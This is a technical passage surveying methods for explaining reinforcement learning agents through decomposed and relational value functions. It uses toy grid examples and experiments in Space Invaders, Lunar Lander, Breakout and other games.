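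The overestimate can stop an agent from moving. Laroche and colleagues put an agent against a wall to its south, with one fruit two cells away in each of the other three directions. Each fruit is worth 1. With a discount of 0.9, moving towards one fruit scores 0.9 for that fruit and 0.729 for each of the other two, a total of 2.358. Bumping into the wall delays all three fruits by one move and scores 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. The agent therefore bumps into the wall forever and collects nothing, although collecting the fruits one after another would be worth about 1.88. Dividing by squared distance doesn't help, because the fruits are equally far away, so every total shrinks by the same factor.

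A list of component values would explain this behaviour badly. It would show that each fruit is still worth 0.81 if the agent stays where it is. That value is correct for an agent that goes for that fruit on its next move, but this agent faces the same choice on every move, so it never goes for any of them.

Laroche and colleagues call such a position an attractor, and they found one in Pac-Boy, a maze game with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts that move at random. With a discount of 0.9, the agent went straight to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close. With a discount of 0.4, it played almost perfectly. They prove that no attractor can occur in a game without chance or penalties if the agent can undo every move and the discount is at most 1 / (number of actions − 1), which is one third for four moves. The agent then keeps making progress, but its policy may still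 be far from the best one.

A low discount also makes the agent short-sighted. At a discount of 0.4, a fruit ten moves away is worth less than 0.0003. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the agent could no longer detect distant fruits reliably. An explanation based on these values would correctly leave out the distant fruits, but only because the designers chose a discount that made them almost worthless.

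Rothkopf and Ballard give conditions under which separately learned values add up exactly. Each part of the state must change independently of the others, have its own reward, and have its own action. Two players on two separate boards meet all three conditions. An agent with one body fails the third condition, even if the objects are independent of each other, because each move changes its position relative to all of them.

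### Vetoing risky moves and following one object

Cobo and colleagues avoid the sum altogether. In their method, object-focused Q-learning, each object class has two value functions. One is the usual Q*, which assumes the best possible play for a single object of that class. The other, Qᴿ, assumes that the agent will move at random afterwards. Its update replaces the best next value with the average over all actions:

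Qᴿ(s, a) ← Qᴿ(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · average Qᴿ(s′, a′) − Qᴿ(s, a) )

Here s contains the agent's own state and the state of one object. The agent can learn both functions from the same moves, because neither update requires it to follow the policy being evaluated.

To choose an action, the agent first removes any that are too risky. An action is safe if Qᴿ(s, a) is above a threshold τ for every object present, and each object class has its own τ. Among the safe actions, the agent takes the one with the highest Q* value for any single object. If no action is safe, it chooses from all actions.

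The ordinary Q* would be a poor measure of risk. In the second layout, it is 0 for every move except stepping onto the circle, because a perfect player can always avoid the circle later. Cobo and colleagues point out that a second object may block the escape at the last moment. They also considered assuming the worst possible play, but that makes a distant bomb look as dangerous as a close one whenever both could hit the agent. Assuming random play gives graded values. On a board without edges and with a discount of 0.9, Qᴿ for the circle is −1 for moving up, about −0.20 for moving left or right, and about −0.14 for moving down.

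How the agent uses these values depends on the threshold. With τ = −0.5, only moving up is too risky, and the cross gives each of the other three moves a value of 0.729. With τ = −0.15, moving left or right is also too risky, so the agent moves down. With τ = −0.1, the strictest of these thresholds, no move is safe. The agent then considers all four again and makes the riskiest move, up onto the circle, because the cross gives it the highest value, 0.9.

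The agent learns the thresholds by trial and error. Each one starts at a small fraction of the worst possible value. The agent adjusts one class at a time by trying thresholds 10% higher and lower, playing 100 games with each setting in the main experiments, and keeping the best. In single test runs, the thresholds for bombs oscillated at first but reached the same values from different starting points.

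Cobo and colleagues prove that the estimates of Q* and Qᴿ converge to their true values for every object class. The proof assumes that objects are independent, meaning that what happens to an object and the reward it gives depend only on that object, the agent and the agent's action. It therefore does not cover games in which one object changes another's value. If objects are independent, each class is a separate small learning problem, and objects of the same class provide separate experience of it. Watkins and Dayan's proof applies to each problem, with an average in place of the maximum for Qᴿ.

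The theorem is about the component values and doesn't guarantee that the combined policy is good. It also requires learning rates that shrink over time, but the experiments used a constant rate of 0.25. With a constant learning rate, the estimates can keep fluctuating in a game with chance events.

Independence also makes the method fast. If a game has m objects with k possible states each, a single table has to cover k^m combinations, whereas each class needs only k states. With five objects and 100 states each, that is ten billion combinations compared with 100 states per class.

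The Space Invaders test had 12 enemies, each with a 0.004 probability of dropping a bomb per time step. The agent earned 100 points for destroying an enemy and lost 1,000 if a bomb hit the ship or an enemy reached the bottom of the screen. At each step the ship could move left, move right or stay still, with or without firing, but only one of its bullets could be on the screen at a time.

Object-focused Q-learning scored higher, averaged over ten runs, than all the alternatives Cobo and colleagues tested. Ordinary Q-learning improved so slowly that its average discounted reward was still below 250 after five million games. An agent that used the largest single value ignored bombs, because some enemy always had a positive value.

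An agent that used the plain sum never fired, which Cobo and colleagues attribute to the illusion of control. Firing now was better only for the enemy that the ship could hit soonest. For every other enemy it was better to wait, since a bullet already in flight would delay the shot at that enemy.

Some made-up timings show how lopsided the sum can be. With the discount of 0.99 that they used, if a bullet takes ten steps to arrive, firing now instead of one step later raises the nearest enemy's value from 89.5 to 90.4. If the ship could line up with another enemy in three steps, firing now lowers that enemy's value from 87.8 to 81.8. This loss of 6.0 outweighs the gain of 0.9, and there were eleven other enemies. The same comparison comes up at the next step, so the ship waits again. A list of component values would show eleven enemies as reasons for holding fire, each because of a later shot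 that the ship never takes.

The plain sum did much better in Normandy, a simpler game in which the agent crosses a 10-by-20 grid under cannon fire to collect two prizes. There, the sum came a close second to Cobo and colleagues' own method. They suggest that the illusion did no harm in this game because, with only two prizes, the agent went to the closer one.

Object-focused Q-learning gives explanations in two steps. In the second layout, with τ = −0.5, the agent ruled out moving up because an agent moving at random afterwards would lose too much to the circle, then chose among the remaining moves by the value of the cross. In Space Invaders, an explanation would name the bomb that ruled out a move and the enemy that the ship was targeting. Such an explanation usually remains valid on the next move, because the enemy that the ship can destroy soonest usually stays the same from one step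 to the next.

In the first step, a Qᴿ of −0.20 measures how dangerous it would be to ignore the circle. It doesn't predict how much the agent will lose, because the agent doesn't move at random. The only justification for the threshold is that it scored well in trial games. An untried move can also pass the test, because its Qᴿ may still be at a starting value of 0.

The second step names only one object, which is faithful because the others don't affect the choice among safe moves. But this also means that the agent never adds up the gains from several objects. It would go for a single cross two cells away, worth 0.9, over three crosses side by side in the other direction, the nearest of which is three cells away and worth 0.81.

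The veto also doesn't fully remove the mistake about moving down in the second layout. The cross's value of 0.729 is still calculated for a route through the circle's cell, which the agent would refuse to enter. The agent no longer adds this value to anything, but it is still the value of a separate policy. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, remove the mismatch by having every component learn values for the joint policy, which is the one the agent follows. Cobo and colleagues tested agents of this kind in which each component could see only its own class of object, and these did worst of all in Space Invaders.

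## Comparing two actions part by part

Russell and Zimdars call their method Q-decomposition. Each component has its own reward signal and its own learner, and a central arbitrator adds up the components' Q-values and takes the action with the highest sum. The learners use Sarsa, a variant of Q-learning named after the five items in each update (state, action, reward, next state, next action). In standard form, the rule for component k is:

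Qₖ(s, a) ← Qₖ(s, a) + α · ( rₖ + γ · Qₖ(s′, a′) − Qₖ(s, a) )

Here rₖ is the component's share of the reward, and a′ is the action the agent took next, even if another action would have brought this component more reward. All components therefore estimate values for the same policy, and their sum is that policy's Q-value. Russell and Zimdars report that an agent built this way reaches a globally optimal policy, but an agent whose components each use ordinary Q-learning does not.

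However, Sarsa evaluates the policy used in training, including its random moves. In the second layout, where the circle stands between the agent and the cross, an agent that moves at random 10% of the time sometimes steps onto the circle while walking round it. The circle's part of the value for moving right then settles at about −0.02. Designers usually switch off the random moves after training. The agent then never touches the circle, so the −0.02 reflects a risk that no longer exists.

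### Updating every component with the jointly best action

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, point out this problem and add that less exploration would not cure it. An explanation needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent learns those values only by trying the actions. Their own rule first finds the next action with the highest sum and then updates every component with it:

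a⁺ = argmax Σₖ Qₖ(s′, a′)

Qₖ(s, a) ← Qₖ(s, a) + α · ( rₖ + γ · Qₖ(s′, a⁺) − Qₖ(s, a) )

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. (The first line of the paper's pseudo-code has s where the text has s′, presumably by mistake.) As in Q-learning, the agent can explore freely because the update uses the best next action whether or not the agent takes it.

This rule corrects the value of moving down in the second layout, which was 0.729 under separate learning. When the agent has gone down and comes back up to its starting cell, the joint rule compares the sums there, which are −0.1 for up and 0.729 for right. It therefore passes back the cross's value for moving right, not the 0.9 for moving up. That gives 0.656 for the cell below and 0.590 for moving down, which removes the false tie between down and the two sideways moves.

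Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, when values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, every component converges with probability 1 to its value under the optimal policy. Standard proofs rely on updates that reduce the error on average. The update for a single component does not do this early in training, because its target jumps whenever a different next action comes to have the highest total value. The proof shows that these jumps stop after a finite number of updates, after which the standard argument applies to each component.

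The theorem refers to one optimal policy, but there may be several, and their components can differ even though their total Q-values are the same. Suppose a game ends when the agent reaches either of two equally distant crosses, and each cross has its own component. A first move that keeps both within reach has the same total value whichever cross the agent goes for later, but that value appears only in the chosen cross's component. The explanation of the first move therefore depends on how the agent later breaks the tie.

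Each component also needs the whole state as input, since the circle's position now affects how soon the agent reaches the cross. On the five-by-five board, this increases each table from 320 entries to 55,200, so the joint policy loses most of the size advantage of separate tables. The joint-policy agents in Cobo and colleagues' Space Invaders test may have failed because they lacked this input. According to Russell and Zimdars, much smaller state descriptions are enough in some tasks.

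Juozapaitis and colleagues tested neural network versions in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures. They compared their rule with Sarsa and with the Hybrid Reward Architecture, a 2017 method that updates each component as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that component, which causes the illusion of control. The grid was small enough for them to calculate the exact component values of each agent's current policy. Their agent and the Sarsa agent both learned the optimal policy and nearly exact component values, so the Cliffworld results do not demonstrate the weakness they attribute to Sarsa.

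When the third agent stood directly below a treasure, it moved right, into a wall, instead of taking it, and stayed there until the game ended. For every move that kept the game going, the gold component included gold that the agent could still collect from among the cliffs. The treasure component still included the expected reward for the treasure after each of those moves, so the two components together gave bumping into the wall a higher value than taking the treasure.

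### Reward types and object classes

Juozapaitis and colleagues split the reward by type, and a reward type does not have to be an object. Types and objects match when each reward comes from contact with one object, as in the toy game. They also match in Cliffworld, where the types are cliff, gold, monster and treasure, although the treasure type covers one treasure worth 1 and another worth 15.

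The reward can also be split more finely. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues built a grid game in which the agent collects fruit from fixed places while lightning strikes at random. They gave each of the eight fruit locations its own reward type and added a ninth for lightning. This makes it possible to refer to a particular fruit in an explanation, which a single reward type for all fruit would not allow.

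In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket, the reward types do not correspond to separate objects. They include the penalty for crashing, the bonus for landing safely, the fuel used by the main and side engines, and the rocket's angle and speed. Nearly all of these concern the rocket itself, so the components show what the agent stands to gain or lose, but not which object in its surroundings is responsible.

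### The difference between two actions

The component values for "right" do not by themselves explain why the agent preferred right to up. For that, Erwig and colleagues subtract one action's components from the other's:

Δₖ(s, a₁, a₂) = Qₖ(s, a₁) − Qₖ(s, a₂)

They call the list of these differences, one per component, a reward difference explanation. A positive Δₖ is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason for a₂. With values for the joint policy, the second layout gives:

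| Comparison | Cross | Circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right against up | 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171 | 0 − (−1) = +1 | +0.829 |
| Right against down | 0.729 − 0.590 = +0.139 | 0 − 0 = 0 | +0.139 |

In the first row, moving right delays reaching the cross by two moves, which lowers the value by 0.171, but it also avoids the circle, which raises it by 1. In the second row, the only difference is that the agent reaches the cross sooner by moving right, which the plain sum did not show.

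The second row also has a gap, because it doesn't show the circle's influence. Without the circle, right and down would tie, because the agent could come back up and walk straight to the cross. The cross's entry is +0.139 only because the circle blocks that route, yet the circle's own entry is 0. The difference vector correctly shows which rewards differ between the two moves, but the 0 doesn't mean the circle is irrelevant. Finding its influence requires removing it and recalculating the values.

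### The smallest set of reasons that is enough

With nine or more components, a difference vector becomes hard to read. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the largest advantages, as many as it takes to outweigh every disadvantage. Juozapaitis and colleagues define it in two parts. The total disadvantage of a₁ is the sum of all the negative differences, taken as positive amounts:

d = Σ |Δₖ|, over all k with Δₖ < 0

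MSX⁺ = the smallest set M of components with Σ Δₖ > d, summed over M

If several sets are equally small, the one with the largest sum is chosen. To find this set, one can add the advantages from largest to smallest and stop once their sum exceeds d.

The second part lists the disadvantages that make all of these advantages necessary. Let v be the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ without the smallest one. Then:

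MSX⁻ = the smallest set M of components with Σ (−Δₖ) > v, summed over M

For right against up, d is 0.171. The circle's advantage of 1 exceeds d, so MSX⁺ contains only the circle. Removing that advantage leaves v = 0. The cross's disadvantage of 0.171 exceeds this, so MSX⁻ contains only the cross. The agent preferred right because up hits the circle, and avoiding that outweighs reaching the cross two moves sooner.

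For right against down there is no disadvantage, so d = 0. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that both sets are then empty, which shows that one action is at least as good in every respect. Their formula gives a different result, because an empty set sums to 0 and 0 is not greater than 0. Applied literally, it puts the cross in MSX⁺ and finds no valid MSX⁻. Naming the cross is more useful here, since it is the only difference between the two moves.

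In the fruit game, Erwig and colleagues compared moving right with moving up in one position. Four components counted against moving right, for a total of 0.20, and the advantages from three fruits were enough to outweigh them, with a total of 0.22. When they compared moving right with moving left, a single fruit's advantage of 0.14 outweighed losses of about 0.12. They also computed the explanation for all pairs of actions under an optimal policy and found that one component was enough in the vast majority of cases.

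These explanations are short partly because they compare only two actions at a time. An earlier method by Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) had to prove that the chosen action was better than all the others at once, and each alternative may be worse for a different reason. The length also depends on how finely the designers divide the rewards. If they had recorded the toy game's circle as ten separate penalties of 0.1, the explanation for choosing right over up would need two of them.

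Juozapaitis and colleagues also used these explanations to look for faults, which nobody had done with the 2016 agent's tables. In Lunar Lander, they examined a trained agent near the landing pad, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most. Instead, the minimal sufficient explanation for firing the main engine was dominated by the rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad. These are shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. The real rewards for landing and crashing had hardly any influence, and this was usually true at other points in the game too. This matters because an agent that lands well by following shaping rewards may stop doing so in situations where those rewards no longer favor a safe landing.

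The Hybrid Reward Architecture agent effectively chose to crash, and its difference vector showed that doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Some of its components also had large positive values for rewards that can only be negative. The researchers traced these values to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. Adam produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. A single total would probably have hidden this error. The researchers had built the system themselves, so the case studies are evidence that component values help experts with debugging.

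### Many splits for one policy

All of this depends on training each component with its own reward. Suppose instead that a network has one output for the cross and one for the circle, but training only compares their sum with the total reward. Then for any function f of the state and action, one can replace the outputs by:

Q_cross(s, a) + f(s, a) and Q_circle(s, a) − f(s, a)

The sum stays the same for every action, so the agent behaves exactly as before and training has no reason to prefer one version over the other. If f has the same value for all actions in a state, the component values change but the differences between actions do not. If it varies between actions, the explanation changes too. Three splits of the same totals for the second layout, 0.729 for right and −0.1 for up, illustrate this:

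| Split | Right (cross, circle) | Up (cross, circle) | Right against up (cross, circle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on separate rewards | 0.729, 0 | 0.9, −1 | −0.171, +1 |
| Alternative | 1, −0.271 | 0, −0.1 | +1, −0.171 |
| Equal halves | 0.3645, 0.3645 | −0.05, −0.05 | +0.4145, +0.4145 |

The alternative split exactly reverses the reasons for the action. Its minimal sufficient explanation is that the agent went right because of the cross and accepted a small loss from the circle. A reader could not spot the error from the signs, because the cross's values are never negative and the circle's are never positive.

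Separate reward signals rule out the alternative split. The cross reward arrives on the fourth move after going right, so the updates would pull the cross's value from 1 back to 0.729. Once the rewards and the policy are fixed, each component has only one correct value, but the designer still chooses how to divide the reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the player can eat ghosts only after swallowing an energy pill. If the designer credits the points for eating a ghost to the ghost, the explanations will show the pill as almost worthless in itself, even though the agent is heading for it.

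Designers often know a natural way to divide the reward because they wrote the reward function. *TalkToAgent* (2025) instead uses a language model to read the function's code, identify its meaningful parts and rewrite it to return each part separately. The system also splits the Q-value by time to show when each reward should arrive. One could check that the rewritten parts add up to the original reward, but simply splitting the reward into two equal halves would also pass, so a person still has to judge whether each part matches its label.

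### Learning the split from the total reward

In other tasks, only the total reward is available. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tries to recover the parts by requiring that each part should depend on as few features of the state as possible, and on something that the others do not. Splitting the reward into equal halves fails the first requirement because both halves depend on every feature that the total does. Giving the whole reward to one component and 0 to the other fails the second. The network learns a mask for each component that selects its features. Training penalises large masks, masks that overlap, and parts that do not add up to the observed reward.

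Lin and colleagues tested the method in a game with a treasure worth +2 and a moving monster worth −2. The network received the coordinates of the agent, treasure and monster, but only the total reward. As intended, one mask came to select the agent and the treasure, and the other the agent and the monster. When the agent touched both objects at once, the total reward was 0, but the network predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster.

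In the paper's four printed examples, the two components are wrong by up to 0.16, always in opposite directions, so the total is never off by more than 0.08. One would expect this if some reward could still move between the components unnoticed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that several splits may satisfy their requirements. Their example is swapping the two components, which is harmless once a person has labelled them. A more serious example is adding an amount to the treasure's part and subtracting it from the monster's, where the amount depends only on the agent's position and move. Both parts already depend on the agent, so neither mask has to change and the requirements cannot exclude this split.

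On Atari games the separation was rougher. In Gopher, a farmer earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for hitting a gopher. In two printed examples, RD2 assigned 0.21 and 0.24 of the gopher reward to the hole component, both more than the entire reward for filling a hole.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, ran the comparison without such requirements. A network trained in Gopher on the total reward alone attended to irrelevant objects, such as a passing bird, or to nothing in particular. When training also encouraged small, separate sets of features, the network's masks picked out the farmer and the gopher. The researchers still had to check by hand which component belonged to which reward.

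Lu and colleagues also measured how often the agent would choose the same action from the selected features as from the full state. In Gopher, the incentives raised this rate from about 80% to 85%. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the rewards depend on each other, they lowered it from 88% to 66%, so the masks made with the incentives left out information that affected about a third of the agent's choices. Lu and colleagues report that this interdependence also made the predicted rewards less accurate.

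### Changing the weights and ranking the parts

A designer can also weight an agent's separate components. In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) multiply each component by a weight before adding them, and use the action with the highest weighted sum in the updates. They tested this in Coup, a card game in which players may lie about their cards and opponents may challenge them. The agent received a reward of 10 for winning and 1 each for lying successfully, challenging successfully and baiting an opponent into a wrong challenge.

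Keane and colleagues trained one agent with a weight of 1 on winning and 0 on every other component, though it still learned values for those components. They then changed the weight on lying without further training. At a weight of 1, as many as 70% of the agent's actions were lies and it won less often. At negative weights, it almost stopped lying and its win rate barely fell. So the lying component contained usable information about the agent's behaviour, and this test is stronger evidence of that than a plausible-looking bar chart.

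With the new weights, however, the component values again do not match the agent's policy, because they were learned for the policy it followed when only winning counted. A difference vector computed from them may therefore give a wrong estimate of how much lying will follow. Keane and colleagues prove that the weighted total converges, but they note that the result does not cover components with a weight of 0, and lying had a weight of 0 during training.

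*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) applies similar reasoning to recorded matches. It writes each Q-value as a weighted sum of expected future amounts of tactical features, so an analyst can change the weights and see how the ranking of a player's options changes. The expected amounts come from how the teams in the data played, so the new ranking shows which option fits a different preference if play then continues as before. A team that adopted that preference would probably continue differently.

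Some designers do not want any gain, however large, to outweigh a particular loss. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives its agent one Q-function for reward and another for norm violations. The agent compares actions by violations first and uses reward only to break ties. The reason given for this order is that if violations were penalties added to unbounded rewards, a high enough reward could always make a violation worthwhile.

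If the cross in the second layout were worth 10 and stepping on the circle counted as a violation, the components would sum to 8 for up and 7.29 for right. An agent that adds its components would go up, over the circle, while an agent that ranks violations first would go right. The difference vector for right against up would be −1.71 for the cross and +1 for the circle. Because the advantage on the circle doesn't outweigh the disadvantage on the cross, no minimal sufficient explanation exists for going right. A faithful explanation of the second agent has to include its order of priority: it rules out up because of the circle before it compares any values for the cross.

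## Value functions written as logical tests on relations

The agent that gives priority to norm violations decides partly by a test, then by numbers. Relational reinforcement learning, which Džeroski and colleagues presented in 1998, relies much more on tests because it stores Q-values in trees of logical tests.

### A path of tests instead of a sum

A standard example is the blocks world, in which an agent moves one block at a time onto the floor or another block. It can move only blocks with nothing on top of them. A list of facts describes each state, such as on(a, b) for "block a is on block b". Actions have the same form, such as move(a, floor).

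A relational regression tree converts these facts into a value. Each inner node holds a test, and each leaf, where a branch ends, holds a Q-value. Tests can contain variables, so a single test such as "the moved block is on some other block" covers every pair of blocks. To value an action, the agent starts at the top of the tree and follows the branch that matches each test's result until it reaches a leaf.

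In the second layout of the toy game, where the circle stands between the agent and the cross, moving down is worth 0.590. A tree for "down" could reach this value in three tests:

1. Is there a circle one cell down? No.
2. Is there a cross two cells up? Yes.
3. Is there a circle one cell up? Yes, so the value is 0.590. Otherwise it would be 0.729.

The circle's entry in the difference vector comparing right with down was 0. In the tree, the circle appears as a condition, and its effect is the difference between the leaves on either side of the last test, 0.729 − 0.590 = 0.139.

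However, the path for moving up, "circle one cell up, cross two cells up", ends in the single value −0.1 rather than the separate component values −1 and 0.9.

### Why a value tree can be much larger than the policy

Suppose an agent in the blocks world has to put every block on the floor. It receives a reward of 1 when it finishes and 0 before that, and the discount factor is 0.9. Puebla and Doumas (2022), in *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards*, give a rule for this kind of task: if block X is on another block and at the top of its pile, move X to the floor. This rule is an optimal policy for any number of blocks.

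The values are more complicated. With four blocks, they are:

| Blocks resting on other blocks | Move one of these to the floor | Move one of these onto another pile | Move a block from the floor onto a pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.81 | impossible | impossible |

A tree that tests the kind of move and then counts the remaining blocks needs seven leaves for four blocks and 25 for ten. Moving a block to the floor is best in every row. The rows differ only because the values also depend on the distance to the goal, which does not affect the choice of move.

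This extra detail can make the tree fail on larger problems. An agent trained on four blocks never sees more than three blocks resting on others, so for moving a block to the floor, its tree might have one leaf for "three or more" with a value of 0.81. For moving a block onto another pile, the last leaf would be "two or more", also with a value of 0.81. If the agent faces ten blocks, five of them resting on others, the tree gives both moves a value of 0.81, although the true values are 0.656 for moving a block to the floor and 0.590 for moving it onto another pile.

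For this reason, the agent in the original work on relational reinforcement learning also learns a policy directly. It uses its Q-values to label actions as optimal or not optimal, then learns a second tree that predicts the label. In this task, the policy tree needs to test only whether the block rests on another block and whether the move is to the floor.

If the agent acts on the policy tree, the path through that tree is a short, faithful explanation of its move. But the path ends in a label, so it doesn't show whether a rejected move would have added one step or ruined the task. Any mistakes in the Q-values also carry over to the labels derived from them.

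A reader can remove much of the clutter from the value tree by comparing the paths of two actions in the same state. In this task, the number of remaining blocks appears on both paths and favours neither action, while the kind of move differs between them.

### Growing a tree during play

The relations that the tree tests must be chosen, and Puebla and Doumas wanted to model how people pick out the few useful relations among the many that hold in any scene. Their relational regression tree learner grows its trees while the agent plays, using a method that Kurt Driessens and colleagues introduced in 2001. Unlike most relational reinforcement learning, it learns rules about named objects, without variables. Puebla and Doumas think that people also learn such specific rules first and generalise them later by comparing situations.

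The learner keeps a separate tree for each action. In Breakout there are four actions: left, right, "fire", which launches the ball, and doing nothing. A hand-written program finds the centres of the paddle and the ball from their colours and shapes. The learner can then choose among four candidate relations:

- the horizontal position of the paddle compared with the ball
- the vertical position of the paddle compared with the ball
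- the horizontal position of the ball compared with its position one step earlier
- the vertical position of the ball compared with its position one step earlier

Each of the four relations takes the value "more", "same" or "less", so a table of all combinations would have 81 rows. Puebla and Doumas call a three-way split on one of these relations "comparative". They also tested the older kind of split, which they call "logical", where each test checks whether a statement is true or false.

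Every tree begins as a single leaf, which holds one value for the action whatever the state. The agent updates the leaf it reaches by the usual Q-learning rule. Meanwhile, it records how the Q-values at that leaf vary, both overall and within the groups that each candidate relation would create. For a group of values, let J be the sum of their squared distances from the group's mean. The learner then calculates:

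F = (J_more + J_same + J_less) / J_all

F is the share of the variation that would remain after the split. For example, suppose the leaf for "right" has produced nine values, three for each position of the paddle:

| Paddle compared with ball | Values | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of it | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Same column | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Right of it | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |

Without a split, the nine values have a mean of 4 and a J of 30. Splitting on this relation therefore gives F = 6/30 = 0.2. If the ball's vertical movement divided the same values into (1, 4, 7), (2, 5, 5) and (3, 3, 6), each group would also have a mean of 4, so F would be 1 and the split would explain none of the variation in the values.

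An F-test converts each ratio into a p-value, the probability of a ratio at least that low if the split made no real difference. The learner picks the candidate with the smallest p-value and splits the leaf if that p-value is below 0.001. It requires at least 100,000 visits before testing and limits each tree to a depth of ten tests.

With so many visits, the F-test is easy to pass. If both variances in the ratio come from 100,000 independent values, an F of about 0.98 is low enough, so a relation can enter the tree even if it removes only 2% of the variation. The values are not independent, because they are successive estimates from one learning run, and this makes the p-values even less trustworthy. A relation's presence in the tree is therefore little indication of the size of its effect, which can be seen by comparing the values in the leaves below it.

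### What the trees looked like in three games

Puebla and Doumas trained each version of the learner on Breakout ten times, for two million steps per run. They kept the best set of trees from each run and tested it on 100 games. Eight of the ten runs with comparative splits averaged more than 50 points, but only three of the ten with logical splits did. The best runs of the two versions scored about the same.

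In the best comparative run, all four trees split on the horizontal relation between paddle and ball. Puebla and Doumas translate the trees into one rule: move left if the paddle is right of the ball, move right if it is left of the ball, and choose "fire" if they are at the same horizontal position.

Suppose again that the paddle is at column 60 and the ball at column 40. The difference is 20 pixels, which exceeds the tolerance of six, so the relation is "more". The agent follows the "more" branch in each of the four trees and finds the highest leaf value in the tree for "left". The explanation is that the agent moved left because the paddle was to the right of the ball. If the ball were at column 55, the difference would be within the tolerance and the agent would choose "fire".

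During play, "fire" and doing nothing both leave the paddle where it is. According to Puebla and Doumas, the agent preferred "fire" because a game doesn't start without it. The path to that leaf shows only that the paddle and ball are level, which is no reason to prefer either action.

The Breakout explanation is short because all four trees test the same relation. In the best run with logical splits, the tree for "left" also tested whether the ball was moving up or down, and the other trees distinguished fewer paddle positions. Explaining a choice then means combining conditions from several trees. If four trees each tested a different three-valued relation, there would be 81 combinations. None of the trees can test anything about the wall of bricks, because the researchers left it out of the description.

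Pong adds an opponent's paddle, and the learner had eleven candidate relations. The opponent follows the ball closely, so an untrained learner playing at random almost never scores. Puebla and Doumas therefore added 0.1 to the reward at every step to encourage longer games. The best run again learned to follow the ball, this time vertically. Three comparative runs averaged about 14 points in games played to 21, while the best logical run averaged about nine.

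The bonus makes the values in the Pong trees harder to interpret. With a discount of 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 per step in an endless game would be worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, while winning a point is worth 1. A leaf combines the two in a single number, so a reader can't tell whether the agent prefers a move for the expected points or for a longer expected game. Separate components for points and for the bonus would show which.

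In Demon Attack, the player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at demons and avoids their missiles. A table of all the relations that Puebla and Doumas allowed would have about 825 billion rows, but the learner used very few tests. Seven of the ten comparative runs averaged over 2,500 points, while the best logical run averaged about 1,700. Every run beat a random player that always fired.

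The trees from the best run split only for two of the six actions, "fire" and "move right and fire", and both tested whether the enemy missile was to the left or right of the ship. The resulting rule was:

| Ship compared with missile | Action |
|---|---|
| Right of it | Stay and fire |
| Same column | Move right and fire |
| Left of it | Move left and fire |

The tree for "move left and fire" is a single leaf, so the action has the same value in every state. When the ship is to the left of the missile, the agent chooses this action because the other two have lower values. An explanation of the choice therefore has to include the paths taken through the rejected actions' trees, because the chosen action's tree contains no tests.

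The Demon Attack rule also has no condition about demons, even though the ship earns points by shooting them. A path contains only conditions that distinguish one value from another, so it omits demons if firing earns about the same number of points wherever the missile is. A value function written as a sum would still attribute part of the value to them. When there is no missile on the screen, the rule picks an action at random, so no relation explains what the ship does.

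### Splits that the learner cannot undo

These compact rules come from the best of ten runs in each game. Puebla and Doumas also examined the trees from the worst runs in Pong and Demon Attack to find out what went wrong. In Pong, the trees for two actions had split first on the ball's vertical movement. In Demon Attack, the tree for "fire" had split first on a vertical relation to the enemy missile. The learner cannot remove a split, and later splits didn't make up for these first ones.

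The researchers could read the trees and trace poor play to a particular test near the top. However, like Juozapaitis and colleagues, they were examining a system they had built themselves.

The learner makes its first splits when it has the least experience to base them on. In Breakout, the formula Puebla and Doumas used still gave a chance of a random move above 80% after 400,000 steps. A test at the top of a tree may therefore have helped explain early estimates but be unimportant for the agent's final values. Every path still starts with that test, so a reader is likely to take it for the main reason. Puebla and Doumas suggest adding operations that other researchers had already developed for restructuring a tree during learning.

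Another problem is that the tree may never include a relation that matters a great deal but seldom applies. In the researchers' example, the ship should dodge small enemies because they descend too fast for it to shoot, but this applies only when such an enemy is on the screen. The F-test compares candidates fairly only if the agent has seen each of them about equally often, so the researchers discarded states without a ball in Breakout and states without an enemy missile in Demon Attack.

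### One function for every object in a class

In 2003, Carlos Guestrin and colleagues used relations differently, keeping the sum over objects. They worked with relational Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process formally describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In the relational version, as Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) define it in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, the designer specifies classes of objects, relations and types of action. The same description then covers boards with any number of objects.

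Guestrin and colleagues gave each class one local value function, which all objects of that class share. The value of a state, meaning the discounted sum of rewards expected from that state onwards, is approximately the sum over all objects:

V(s) ≈ Σ_C Σ_o V_C(s_o)

The outer sum runs over the classes C, and the inner sum runs over the objects o in each class. The local state s_o contains the object's own attributes and can include those of related objects. On a board with five crosses, the agent applies the cross function to each cross and needs no further training.

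In the toy game, the cross function could depend on the distance to the cross and on whether a circle blocks the straight route. A cross two cells away is worth 0.9 if the route is clear and 0.729 if a circle blocks it. The circle function can be 0, because a good player never touches the circle. The explanation for the second layout would be that the cross contributes 0.729 rather than 0.9 because a circle blocks the route. This combines the two forms, since each object has its own share of the value and each share has its own conditions.

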